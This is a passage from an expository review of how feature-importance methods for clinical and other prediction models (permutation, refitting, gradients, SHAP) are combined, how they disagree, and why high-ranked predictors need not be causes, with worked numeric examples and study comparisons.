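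In two patients examined closely, the gradient methods gave nearly all the credit to the current reading and almost none to the hours before it. The scores also changed a great deal between predictions five minutes apart, although the patients were in circulatory failure at both times. Shuffling or removing one value at a time (permutation and occlusion) produced maps that looked like random noise. Sood and Craven's method avoids this by shuffling whole stretches of a series. The permutation and occlusion maps even gave credit to readings taken after the prediction, which the model could not use. This credit probably comes from how the software combines the outputs for different times.

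Yadav and Subbian prefer DynaMask and a similar method, ExtremalMask, whose scores varied smoothly and rose before the failure began. These patterns are weak evidence of faithfulness, because DynaMask rewards smooth masks and its maps would look smooth even if the model reacted abruptly to each reading. Yadav and Subbian didn't measure comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Yeo and colleagues found that DynaMask usually trailed integrated gradients and that ExtremalMask, which they adapted to irregular records, did about as well as chance. The model's task also covers only patients who are not yet in failure, so its outputs at the moments chosen for the gradient comparison may mean little.

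### From the model to the patient

All of these tests change only records or datasets. If deleting a metformin prescription lowers the predicted risk, the model uses the prescription, but the test does not show what would happen if the patient stopped taking the drug.

A ranking can also be faithful to a model that predicts poorly. In Fan and colleagues' benchmark, the F-scores for ketoacidosis were between 0.06 and 0.17, and the transformer predicted length of stay correctly for 24% of samples, compared with 58 to 59% for the other two models. Explaining those predictions correctly would reveal little about ketoacidosis or long stays.

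Medical plausibility has to be tested separately from faithfulness to the model, and the two tests can rank methods differently. Yeo and colleagues checked whether each method's top events were severe readings on SOFA, a scale of organ failure. On a pretrained transformer, WinIT matched the severe readings best, with an AUROC of 0.61 against 0.55 for integrated gradients. But it scored lower on comprehensiveness, which measures faithfulness to the model, at 0.030 against 0.051.

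Cheong and colleagues also compared rankings with medical knowledge, using American Medicare claims to predict infection with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium. Among the LSTM's top 30 events, 12 were risk factors that clinicians or earlier studies had identified, including a previous infection and bowel surgery. That is slightly fewer than the 14 or so expected from picking 30 events at random, because nearly half of the roughly 1,000 events in the model were known risk factors.

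## How scores are combined into one measure

Shuffling each predictor, refitting the model without it and computing gradients produces three rankings, but most readers want one. A combined score is one number per predictor made from two or more importance measures. To compute it, the analyst puts the measures on a common scale and decides how much weight to give each. Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025) note in *WISCA* that there is no established framework for integrating explanations from different methods, and the ways of combining measures now in use can rank the same predictors differently.

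### Why raw scores cannot be added

Adding raw scores of different kinds can produce a ranking that depends on the units of the output. Permutation and refitting scores are changes in loss, while a gradient-based score is usually a share of the output. For a model that predicts blood pressure with squared-error loss, permutation and refitting scores are in squared millimetres of mercury and gradient-based scores are in millimetres of mercury. Suppose predictor A has a permutation score of 20 and an average attribution of 2, and predictor B has 15 and 3. The sums are 22 for A and 18 for B. Converting to kilopascals divides the permutation scores by about 56 and the attributions by 7.5, so the sums become 0.62 for A and 0.67 for B. B now ranks first, although the predictions are the same.

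A shared unit is not enough to make scores suitable for adding. In the three-predictor model, the permutation scores (2.00, 2.00 and 0.72) and the refitting scores (0.19, 0.19 and 0.36) are both changes in squared loss. Their sums (2.19, 2.19 and 1.08) rank the predictors in the same order as the permutation scores because those scores are larger.

Hsu, Jhu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features*, predicted which patients of a Taipei emergency department would return within three days with a serious problem, such as one needing intensive care. One branch of their network processes six vital signs and another processes 19 fixed features, such as age and triage level. They scored the vital signs by the average size of the gradient and the fixed features by attention weights. Heart rate ranked first among the vital signs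 and major chronic disease first among the fixed features, but the scores can't show which of these two matters more.

Dividing each list by its total would not fix this. Both lists would then sum to 1, so the average vital sign would get 0.167 and the average fixed feature 0.053, only because there are fewer vital signs. A comparison needs a measure that covers both groups. Hsu and colleagues had one in the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes. It fell from 0.094 to 0.039 when they left out the fixed-feature branch, but only to 0.074 when they left out the vital-sign branch. They nevertheless write that, according to their importance analysis, the vital-sign branch contributes more. The removal results suggest that the fixed-feature branch does, although the test set had only about 40 serious returns.

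### The recipes and what they do to the running example

Let $s_{jm}$ be the score of predictor $j$ under measure $m$, with $M$ measures in total. An analyst can divide each score by the sum of that measure's scores, divide it by the largest one, or use min-max scaling, which sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$\frac{s_{jm}}{\sum_k s_{km}}, \qquad \frac{s_{jm}}{\max_k s_{km}}, \qquad \frac{s_{jm}-\min_k s_{km}}{\max_k s_{km}-\min_k s_{km}}$$

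The combined score is then a weighted average of the rescaled scores $\tilde s_{jm}$, with weights $w_m$ that add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary mean.

$$C_j = \sum_{m} w_m\,\tilde s_{jm}$$

Alternatively, the analyst can replace the scores by their ranks $r_{jm}$ and take the mean or median rank, or multiply the scores and take a root, which gives the geometric mean:

$$\bar r_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m r_{jm}, \qquad G_j = \Big(\prod_m s_{jm}\Big)^{1/M}$$

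With only two measures, the mean and the median rank are the same.

Dividing by the sum turns the permutation scores into 0.424, 0.424 and 0.153, and the refitting scores into 0.257, 0.257 and 0.486. For the ranks, tied predictors share the average of their places, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ rank 1.5 under permutation and 2.5 under refitting, while $X_3$ ranks 3 and 1. These are the results of merging the two measures with equal weights:

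| Recipe | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the sum, then average | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.320 |
| Divide by the maximum, then average | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.680 |
| Min-max scaling, then average | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Geometric mean of the shares | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.272 |

Two of the combination methods give a three-way tie, and the others put $X_1$ and $X_2$ ahead by varying margins. $X_1$ scores nearly three times as high as $X_3$ under permutation but about half as high under refitting. The correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ causes this reversal. The combined score hides it, so someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the three predictors matter about equally.

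The order in the first row is also fragile. If the permutation scores get less than 46% of the weight instead of 50%, $X_3$ moves into first place. Adding other predictors can also put $X_3$ first. Suppose the outcome also depends on a second pair of predictors, with the same weights and correlation as $X_1$ and $X_2$ but independent of the first three. The original scores stay the same, but the sums by which the analyst divides them change. The combined scores become 0.200 for $X_1$ and 0.202 for $X_3$.

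The geometric mean avoids that problem because rescaling a whole measure multiplies every predictor's result by the same factor, but it fails when scores are zero or negative, as they often are for weak predictors. Negative scores also distort each predictor's share of the total. With scores of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2, the first predictor's share would be 125%. An analyst can set small negative scores to zero first, assuming they are due to chance.

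Permutation and gradient scores can be combined by converting each to shares and averaging them. The average absolute attributions (0.80, 0.80 and 0.48) become shares of 0.385, 0.385 and 0.231, and averaging these with the permutation shares gives 0.404, 0.404 and 0.192. Both measures rank $X_3$ last, but they agree partly because both leave the trained model unchanged. In this model, each score depends only on a predictor's weight and spread, so the second adds little evidence to the first. If poor training had put a weight of 1.9 on $X_1$ and 0.1 on $X_2$, both measures would have put $X_1$ far ahead of $X_2$.

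The choice of measures therefore implicitly weights the average. Averaging the permutation, gradient and refitting shares gives 0.355, 0.355 and 0.290, because two of the three measures describe the fixed model. Adding SHAP and a second gradient method would lower $X_3$'s share further without adding information about what a refitted model would lose.

### How much the methods disagree on real data

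In an early comparison, *Interpretation of machine learning predictions for patient outcomes in electronic health records*, La Cava, Bauer and colleagues (2019) predicted seven diagnoses, including diabetes, Alzheimer's disease and sleep apnea. They used 147 predictors from the records of 899,128 patients of the Geisinger Health System, an American hospital network. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees, and compared several importance measures across all seven diseases. One of these measures, Gini importance, adds up how much the splits on a predictor improve the separation of cases from non-cases during training.

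| Pair of measures | Squared correlation |
|---|---|
| Permutation: random forest and boosted trees | 0.95 |
| Gini importance: random forest and boosted trees | 0.85 |
| Permutation and coefficient size: logistic regression | 0.81 |
| Coefficient size in regression and Gini importance in the forest | 0.37 |
| Coefficient size in regression and Gini importance in the boosted trees | 0.34 |

The closest agreement was between two tree models scored by the same method. The logistic regression's permutation scores had a squared correlation of at most 0.55 with any measure from another model. The logistic regression also predicted less well, which may explain part of the gap. For diabetes, Gini importance in the boosted trees favoured age and the anion gap, a measure of the balance of salts in the blood. Age should have mattered little, because La Cava and colleagues had matched patients with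 and without each disease by age group. Gini importance favours predictors with many possible cut-offs, such as age in exact years.

La Cava and colleagues prefer permutation importance mainly because its rankings matched clinical expectations, which is evidence that the rankings are plausible. Their study did not include refitting scores or gradients.

Wang, Foti and colleagues (2026) compare all three families in *Air Quality Downscaling with Station-Guided Pseudo-Supervision*, though for air pollution. Their transformer turns a coarse forecast of fine-particle pollution over Europe into a map with a resolution of about one kilometre. For one region, they scored each input by removing it, by shuffling it, and by measuring the gradient of the output with respect to it. The coarse forecast and the maps of built-up areas scored highest under removal and shuffling, which both measure the change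 in average error. Population density and satellite measurements of airborne particles had slightly negative scores, so the model predicted a little better without their real values.

The gradients, however, were sizeable for most inputs. Wang and colleagues explain that an input can change the output a lot while adding only noise. They treat the methods as complementary and don't merge them. This seems right, because the size of a gradient is never negative, and an average would have given positive scores to two inputs that made the predictions slightly worse.

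### Merged rankings in practice

The nearest thing to a merge of all three families is in Kanca and Türker (2026), in *A Multi-Method Importance and Performance–Efficiency Analysis of Topological Metrics*. They detected cyber-attacks from 21 metrics that describe the shape of graphs drawn from network traffic, and they averaged the ranks from four methods:

$$CS_j = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(r_{j,\text{SHAP}} + r_{j,\text{permutation}} + r_{j,\text{Boruta}} + r_{j,\text{RFE}}\big)$$

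The SHAP scores were estimated from gradients. Boruta tests whether a predictor does better than shuffled copies of the predictors. Recursive feature elimination (RFE) repeatedly trains a random forest and drops the least important predictor, using the forest's own importance score instead of the rise in loss.

Boruta accepted all 21 metrics and ranked every one first, so it added 0.25 to each combined score and did not affect the order. Of the other three methods, SHAP and permutation importance produced similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.82, calculated from the published ranks. RFE's ranking had a correlation of only 0.29 with SHAP's and 0.11 with permutation importance's. One metric ranked first by SHAP, fourth by permutation importance and 14th by RFE, and finished fourth overall. The rankings differ partly because the SHAP and permutation scores describe a neural network,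 while the RFE and Boruta scores describe a random forest trained on averaged inputs, so the combined ranking describes neither model.

Taking the median of the three informative ranks instead of the mean would also move the fourth-placed metric up to third and drop the third-placed one to joint sixth. That would have changed which metrics Kanca and Türker used when they retrained the network on the top three alone. The retrained network's accuracy was 97.1%, compared with 96.0% for all 21 metrics, and the whole experiment took 96% less time. The gain in accuracy is smaller than the variation between test folds (2.3 points for the full set). Kanca and Türker also chose the three metrics using the same data, and they describe the comparison as internal.

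Mehradfar, Sepehri and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning*, did use the median, to merge one measure over three models. They predicted whether 476 formulations of the fatty particles that carry RNA drugs would collect in the liver or elsewhere, based on 808 features. For each model they divided the SHAP scores by their sum and ranked the features:

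$$R_j = \mathrm{median}\big(r_j^{\text{logistic regression}},\, r_j^{\text{random forest}},\, r_j^{\text{boosted trees}}\big)$$

Dividing by the sum doesn't change the ranks within a model, so the shares only break ties between features with the same median rank. If two of the three models rank a feature similarly, its median rank stays close to theirs, whatever its rank in the third. With only the top 20 features, the random forest kept its AUROC of 0.866 and the boosted trees slipped from 0.874 to 0.851, but the logistic regression fell from 0.839 to 0.724. The merged list therefore suited the two tree models much better than the regression.

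Banegas-Luna and colleagues compared several recipes on data with a known answer. They trained six kinds of model on six artificial datasets in which three or four of the 10 to 75 predictors determined the outcome. Their merge covered permutation importance, a random forest's built-in importance, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations, which look for small changes to the input that would alter the prediction. It did not include refitting. Their own recipe, WISCA, scales each method's scores to between 0 and 1 and then weights each case by how certain the model was. For a method that scores single cases, such as integrated gradients, the score of predictor $j$ over $N$ cases is

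$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi'_{ij}\,\big(1 - 4p_i(1-p_i)\big)$$

where $\phi'_{ij}$ is the scaled score and $p_i$ the predicted probability. The weight is 1 when $p_i$ is 0 or 1, 0.64 when it is 0.9 and 0 when it is 0.5. For a quantity such as blood pressure, the weight is $e^{-\alpha|y-\hat y|}$, which shrinks as the prediction error grows. Methods that give one score for the whole dataset, such as permutation importance, keep their scaled scores unchanged.

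WISCA ranked all the relevant predictors first in four of the six datasets and was the best method in a fifth dataset. The plain average and a count of how often each predictor reached the top places also did fairly well. The geometric mean did badly because a single zero makes it zero, whatever the predictor's other scores are. Averaging ranks rarely worked because permutation importance gave many predictors a score of exactly zero, so their order depended on how the software sorted ties.

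WISCA's ranking was closest to those of the random forest and permutation importance, which were also the most accurate methods on their own. Merging the scores therefore protected against choosing a bad method but did not clearly improve on a good one. Banegas-Luna and colleagues drew all the predictors from the same range, 0 to 1, apparently without correlation, so the test doesn't cover the situation in which the measures reverse. With inputs in that range, one of the three outcome classes in the fifth dataset and three of the six in the sixth can never occur, which makes the results for those two datasets hard to interpret.

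In medicine, patients with a risk near 50%, for whom a doctor may most want an explanation, also get almost no weight. If most predicted probabilities are near 0.8, each case has a weight of 0.36, so integrated gradients count for about a third as much as permutation importance. Min-max scaling can also misrank predictors when scores are signed. For the patient with $x_3 = -1$, it turns integrated gradients of 1, 1 and −0.6 into 1, 1 and 0. An irrelevant predictor with a score of zero would become 0.375 and outrank $X_3$. Taking absolute values before scaling avoids this.

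On a real cervical cancer dataset, three of the six models relied most on the Schiller test, in which a doctor applies iodine to the cervix to find abnormal cells. Two others also gave high importance to the record's identification number. The merged scores still showed this fault, as they should, because the fault lies in the models.

### Weights tuned on known answers

Instead of fixing the weights in advance, an analyst can choose the ones that give the best ranking. That requires some way of recognising a good ranking. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, used genes already known to matter in breast cancer. Their network distinguishes tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, projected onto a map of which proteins interact. They converted the scores of each attribution method to percentile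 ranks and first merged them with weights set by judgement:

$$\text{consensus} = \frac{\text{IG} + \text{SA} + 0.5\,\text{LRP}}{2.5}$$

IG stands for integrated gradients, SA for the plain gradient and LRP for layer-wise relevance propagation. The researchers then searched over a grid of weights and chose 0.69 for integrated gradients, 0.31 for the plain gradient and zero for everything else. They ranked each gene by comparing the average score of its close neighbours on the protein map with that of distant proteins. The table shows where four well-known cancer genes ranked among roughly 11,000.

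| Gene | Integrated gradients alone | Weights set by judgement | Tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| BRCA1 | 900 | 149 | 72 |
| ESR1 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| MYC | 27 | 151 | 54 |

The mean rank falls from 257 to 94 to 50, mostly because of BRCA1, while ESR1 and MYC rank lower than they did with integrated gradients alone. From their description of the search, Higgins and colleagues seem to have picked the weights that moved known cancer genes up, and they judged the result on the same four genes, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. It would be fairer to tune the weights on some known genes and check the ranks of others.

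A second problem is that famous cancer genes tend to have many recorded interactions. Higgins and colleagues report that the number of interactions explains only 2% of the variance in the merged scores, compared with 20% for integrated gradients. But the rank correlation between the number of interactions and the scores matters more for a ranking, and it rose from 0.72 for integrated gradients to 0.79 for the tuned score. When Higgins and colleagues corrected for the number of interactions, the four genes stayed near the top under the tuned weights. Higgins and colleagues still call for controls with similar numbers of interactions. The same difficulty would arise with patient records. If an analyst tuned the weights until hypertension and diabetes ranked high in a stroke model, their ranking would no longer be evidence that the model had found them.

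### Averaging models before scoring them

Merging can also reduce the noise in a single measure. Two training runs can give different scores, so an analyst may train several models. The analyst can then average their scores, or average their predictions and score the averaged model. Caraker and colleagues recommended averaging the scores, while Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* for averaging the models.

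Their argument starts from the excess risk $\mathcal{E}$, the amount by which a model's average loss exceeds that of the best possible model. Because a refitting score compares two models, its error is roughly the difference between their excess risks, with $\mathcal{E}_{-j}$ for the model without predictor $j$:

$$\hat\psi_j - \psi_j \approx \mathcal{E}_{-j} - \mathcal{E}$$

The approximation leaves out an error that comes from the limited number of test patients. Averaging the scores of $B$ models leaves the average excess risks, and therefore this error, where they were. Averaging the predictions lowers the excess risk itself, because for a convex loss such as the squared loss the average prediction is never worse than the models are on average. If the models' outputs have a correlation of $\rho$, Paillard and colleagues find that

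$$\hat\psi_j^{\text{averaged model}} - \psi_j \approx \Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\Big)\big(\hat\psi_j^{\text{averaged scores}} - \psi_j\big)$$

Suppose a poorly trained network in the three-predictor model has an excess risk of 0.15 with all predictors and 0.10 without $X_1$. The refitting score of $X_1$ is then 0.14 instead of 0.19. Averaging the scores of ten such networks leaves it at about 0.14. If the networks' outputs have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the outputs instead multiplies both excess risks by 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, which gives a score of about 0.16. The formula assumes that the full and the reduced models have the same bias, meaning the error that all the networks share. Averaging can't remove a shared error, so the real gain may be smaller.

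Paillard and colleagues expect much less benefit for shuffling, because the same model makes the predictions before and after the shuffle, so its excess risk largely cancels. We can check this with the two models with swapped weights, 1.2 and 0.8, whose average is the true model.

| Score of $X_1$ | Weights 1.2 and 0.8 | Weights 0.8 and 1.2 | Average of the scores | Score of the averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
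| Conditional shuffle | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary shuffle | 2.83 | 1.31 | 2.07 | 2.00 |
| Refitting, with a perfect reduced model | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.190 |

The errors cancel exactly for the conditional shuffle but not for the ordinary one. The two models hardly differ on real patients, whose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are similar, but differ much more on the unrealistic patients that an ordinary shuffle creates. With strongly correlated predictors, averaging the models first may therefore help permutation importance more than the theory suggests. The three main simulations by Paillard and colleagues had correlations of 0.3 or none. With integrated gradients, averaging the models first gives the same signed scores as averaging the models' signed scores, provided the baseline is the same.

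In the simulations, which had 20 predictors, refitting scores from averaged models were closer to the truth and separated relevant from irrelevant predictors better, for both random forests and neural networks. The gain was larger when each model had its own random sample of the training data than when only the random starting point differed.

Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They kept the 50 proteins with the strongest individual associations and trained ten boosted-tree models. The averaged model explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for the individual models. The averaged model and the averaged scores both ranked leptin, a hormone from fat tissue, among the important proteins. Only the averaged model clearly picked out two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors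 and are known to fall as body fat rises, while the error bars for the averaged scores largely overlapped zero. This result is plausible, but nobody knows the true ranking of these proteins. A breast cancer dataset is a better test because its driver genes are established, and the averaged model recovered more of them.

Averaging the models suits a researcher who wants to know what the data contain, but not an auditor, who has to score the model in use. The averaged model also hides how much its members differ, as with the 2.83 and 1.31 in the table, so it makes sense to report that range too. Refitting takes a lot of computing, since ten models and PatientTPP's 65 predictors would need 660 training runs, the same number as for averaging the scores.

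Averaging the models doesn't settle the disagreement between measures either. In the example, $X_3$ still ranks last for the averaged model under an ordinary shuffle, but first under refitting if the reduced models are perfect. A table with a column for each measure keeps this reversal visible.

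## Whether a high rank means a cause

The scores described so far measure how a model's predictions change when an analyst alters its input or trains it without a predictor. Doctors and medical researchers usually want to know what would happen to a patient, and they may misread the scores as an answer. Deleting a drug from a record can lower the predicted risk even when stopping the drug would raise the real risk. Merging several scores into one ranking doesn't prevent this mistake, because all the scores depend on the same records.

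### A protective drug that looks harmful

Doctors tend to give more of a drug to sicker patients. Let $S$ be the severity of the illness, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the dose, relative to the average dose, be $D = S + N$, where $N$ is unrelated to severity and also has variance 1. The patient's risk, on some numerical scale, is

$$Y = 2S - 0.5D$$

Each extra unit of the drug lowers the risk by 0.5, so the drug protects patients. But nobody recorded the severity, and the model sees only the dose. The variance of $D$ is 2, and its covariance with $S$ is 1. The best linear prediction of the risk therefore gives the dose a weight of

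$$w = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,D)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(S,D) - 0.5\,\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)} = \frac{2 - 1}{2} = +0.5$$

The weight has the wrong sign because a high dose indicates a severe illness. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the predictor and the outcome.

The permutation score is $2w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(D)$ = 2 × 0.25 × 2 = 1.0. As a check, the model's error before the shuffle is $Y - 0.5D = S - N$, which has a variance of 2, and the shuffle raises the average loss to 3. With the average dose as the baseline, integrated gradients assign an attribution of +1.0 to the dose of a patient who is 2 units above average, although those 2 units lowered the patient's risk by 1.0.

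The model's weight is correct for prediction, since it gives the best linear forecast possible from the dose alone. The attribution would also pass a faithfulness test, because removing the dose from the record changes the prediction by exactly 1.0. The only error is to read the attribution as the effect of the drug. The table compares this model with one that also takes severity as an input and with one trained on data in which the dose was assigned at random (with the same variance of 2).

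| Who set the dose | Severity recorded | Weight of the dose | Permutation score | Attribution to 2 extra units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | No | +0.5 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Doctors | Yes | −0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Chance | No | −0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The permutation score is the same in every row because the formula squares the weight. A permutation ranking therefore can't show whether a drug helps or harms, even when the model has the right weights.

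Confounding can also hide an effect. If severity raised the risk by 1 per unit instead of 2, the dose's weight in the first model would be (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The drug would rank last with a score of zero, although each unit of the dose would still lower the risk by 0.5.

### Other misleading ranks

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated several of these problems at once. They invented 20,000 hospital patients and trained boosted trees to predict kidney disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. The model was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.80 on 100,000 more simulated patients. They then compared its SHAP scores with the causal rules they had written into the simulation.

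In the simulation, insulin had the strongest association with the model's predictions but no effect on kidney disease. Diabetes caused both insulin use and kidney disease, and the model's inputs did not include diabetes. A patient who stopped taking insulin because of this ranking would gain no protection against kidney disease and would probably become sicker.

Smoking ranked last, although it caused kidney disease in the simulation. It acted only by raising blood pressure, which was already an input to the model. A predictor on the causal path can therefore lower the rank of the cause that acts through it. Someone who read the ranking as a list of causes would wrongly conclude that giving up smoking doesn't matter.

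Age had a negative association, even though older people had a higher risk under the simulation's rules. Both age and kidney disease made hospital admission more likely, and the model's training data contained only admitted patients. So a young person in hospital is more likely than an old one to be there because of kidney disease. Statisticians call this collider bias. The negative association holds for hospital patients and may improve forecasts for them, but it's wrong for the general population.

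A predictor can also rank high because the disease causes it. Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-CaRe*, built a synthetic dataset with two real causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a "proxy" that stands for a later symptom. The proxy is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 2 for cases and −2 for non-cases. By Bayes' rule, observing a proxy value $x$ adds

$$\frac{(x+2)^2 - (x-2)^2}{2} = 4x$$

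to the log-odds of the disease. Each of the two causes adds only 1.5 per unit, apart from an extra term for their product. The symptom therefore ranks above the causes in an accurate model, although treating the symptom would not change the disease.

Dates don't fully solve this problem, because a disease can affect the record long before its diagnosis. Diabetes ranked second among the diagnoses in the pancreatic cancer model of Zheng, Khan and colleagues, and a pancreatic tumour can itself cause diabetes. That diabetes can appear earlier than the three months of records the researchers left out.

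Medical care can also reverse an association. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes a model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospitals had a policy of sending asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger.

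### When a score carries causal information

Zhao and Hastie ask when an analyst can nevertheless give a causal reading to a model's output. They start from the partial dependence plot, a common way to show how a model uses one predictor. The analyst sets the predictor to the same value $x_j$ for every patient, leaves the other predictors $X_C$ as they are, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values:

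$$\bar f(x_j) = \mathbb{E}_{X_C}\big[f(x_j, X_C)\big]$$

Zhao and Hastie point out that this formula is identical to the back-door adjustment of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality. Pearl's formula gives the average outcome that would follow if someone actually set the predictor to $x_j$ for everyone. If the model predicts accurately, the two agree when the other predictors meet two conditions, together called the back-door criterion:

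- None of them is an effect of predictor $j$.
- Together they block every back-door path, meaning every chain of causal links between the predictor and the outcome that starts with a cause of the predictor.

If a model includes a variable in the middle of such a chain, that variable usually blocks the chain. But if the variable is a common effect of its two neighbours, like the hospital admissions in Carriero and colleagues' simulation, including it opens the chain.

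The same conditions give permutation importance a causal meaning. For a model that predicts the average outcome of patients with the same predictors, the rise in squared loss after a shuffle is

$$I_j = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(X_j, X_C) - f(X_j', X_C)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $X_j'$ is another patient's value. This is the average squared change in the prediction. If the back-door criterion holds, it is also the average squared change in the expected outcome if someone gave patients each other's values in reality.

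In the drug example, the conditions fail when dose is the only predictor, because the path from dose through severity to risk is open. The partial dependence plot then rises by 0.5 per unit of dose. Adding severity as a predictor blocks the path. The plot then falls by 0.5 per unit, which is the true effect, and the permutation score of 1.0 is the true average squared effect of exchanging doses.

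Suppose next that the drug works entirely by changing a vital sign $B$, where $B$ is $-0.5D$ plus some variation of its own, and that the risk is $2S + B$. The drug's effect is the same as before. But a model that sees $S$, $D$ and $B$ gives the dose a weight of zero, so the dose has a permutation score of zero and a flat plot. The second condition holds, but $B$ violates the first because it's an effect of the drug.

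Even when the conditions hold for one predictor, they may fail for the next in the ranking. In the model with severity and dose, the weight of dose is its total effect, but the weight of severity, 2, is only its direct effect at a fixed dose. Sicker patients also get more of the drug, so an extra unit of severity raises the risk by 1.5 in total. The permutation score of severity is 2 × 2² = 8.0, whereas its total effect would give 2 × 1.5² = 4.5. Comparing the scores of severity and dose therefore compares a direct effect with a total one. Carriero and colleagues cite the same mistake in ordinary regression, the "Table 2 fallacy", in which readers treat every coefficient in a table as a causal effect. They write that the necessary assumptions typically hold for at most one variable in a model.

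Zhao and Hastie found that distance from the main employment centres has direct and total effects of opposite signs on home prices in the Boston housing data. Homes farther from the centres were generally more expensive, and Zhao and Hastie take this as the total effect because distance can't be an effect of the other variables. With the other variables held fixed, a random forest predicted higher prices closer to the centres, though the effect was substantial only at very short distances. The total effect probably reflects the disadvantages of city districts, such as crime. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) describes plots that show total and direct dependence side by side, but the analyst must supply a causal model of how the predictors influence one another.

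Researchers can rarely test the conditions cleanly on real data. To study the effect of air pollution on house prices, Zhao and Hastie assumed that the recorded variables blocked all back-door paths. Their plots from three kinds of model showed house prices hardly changing with nitrogen oxides until the concentration reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices dropped. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding. They call their causal assumptions subjective judgements and don't consider the plots a substitute for a randomised trial or a carefully designed observational study.

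### Granger causality from event scores

When records are dated, researchers can use the fact that causes come before their effects. One event type is a Granger cause of another if its past events improve forecasts of the other, given the past of all other recorded types. In a temporal point process, type $k'$ is not a Granger cause of type $k$ if the intensity $\lambda_k(t)$ never depends on past events of type $k'$, given the rest of the history. A refitting score measures something similar.

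Zhang, Panum and colleagues (2020), in *CAUSE*, estimate these links without refitting. They train a recurrent network that predicts the intensity of every event type, as PatientTPP does. For each gap between two events, they add up the intensity of type $k$ over the gap, which gives the expected number of such events. They then use integrated gradients to divide this number among the earlier events. The baseline keeps all the dates but replaces each event's type with zeros, so an event gets credit for what it was and not for when it happened. The final score is

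$$Y_{k,k'} = \frac{\text{total credit of type-}k'\text{ events for predicting type } k}{\text{number of type-}k'\text{ events}}$$

The network would not normally have seen events without a type, so a penalty during training pushes its predictions for such records towards zero.

CAUSE was compared with four other methods on three synthetic datasets and one real one. The AUC in the table is the chance that a pair of event types with a true link gets a higher score than a pair without one.

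| Data | CAUSE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Events make others more likely | 0.920 | 0.997 |
| Events make others less likely | 0.921 | 0.546 |
| Pairs of events act together | 0.991 | 0.891 |
| Phrases spread between websites | 0.623 | 0.539 |

The method that did best on the first dataset assumes that past events can only add to the intensity, and those data were generated by a process of exactly that kind. CAUSE did much better than the others when events suppressed one another, which matters for medicine, where a treatment should make some events rarer. Its result on the real data is modest, but the ground truth there was only approximate, because Zhang, Panum and colleagues used links between websites to decide which ones influenced which.

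The synthetic data had no hidden confounder like severity, so the tests don't cover the problem in the drug example. In that example, past doses improve the forecast of death, so the dose is a Granger cause by definition and its score would be positive. Zhang, Panum and colleagues say they are studying a weaker notion than true causality. Their score can also be zero for a real link, because it averages positive and negative credits, which can cancel.

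### Attribution along a causal graph

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, require the analyst to supply a graph of which predictors cause which others. They train a small additional model to predict each predictor from its direct causes. Ordinary integrated gradients credit a predictor for its whole distance from the baseline. The new method credits it only for the part that its causes don't explain, and passes the rest of the credit up to those causes:

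$$R_i = \underbrace{\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dh_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha}_{\text{through its effects}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the prediction of predictor $j$ from its causes, $h_i$ is the part of $x_i$ that its causes don't explain, and the sum covers the predictors that $i$ directly affects.

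For a patient with a severity of 1 and a dose of 2, the model that sees both predicts a risk of 1.0. With a baseline of zero, ordinary integrated gradients give severity a score of +2 and the dose −1. The graph has an arrow from severity to dose, and a severity of 1 predicts a dose of 1. The new method counts the −0.5 effect of that predicted dose toward severity, so severity gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the dose gets −0.5. Both pairs of scores add up to the predicted risk.

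The 1.5 is the total effect of severity, which the ordinary score did not show. But withdrawing the drug would raise this patient's risk by 1.0, not by the 0.5 one might expect from the dose's new score. The method is therefore better for finding causes at the start of a causal chain than for judging a treatment in the middle of one.

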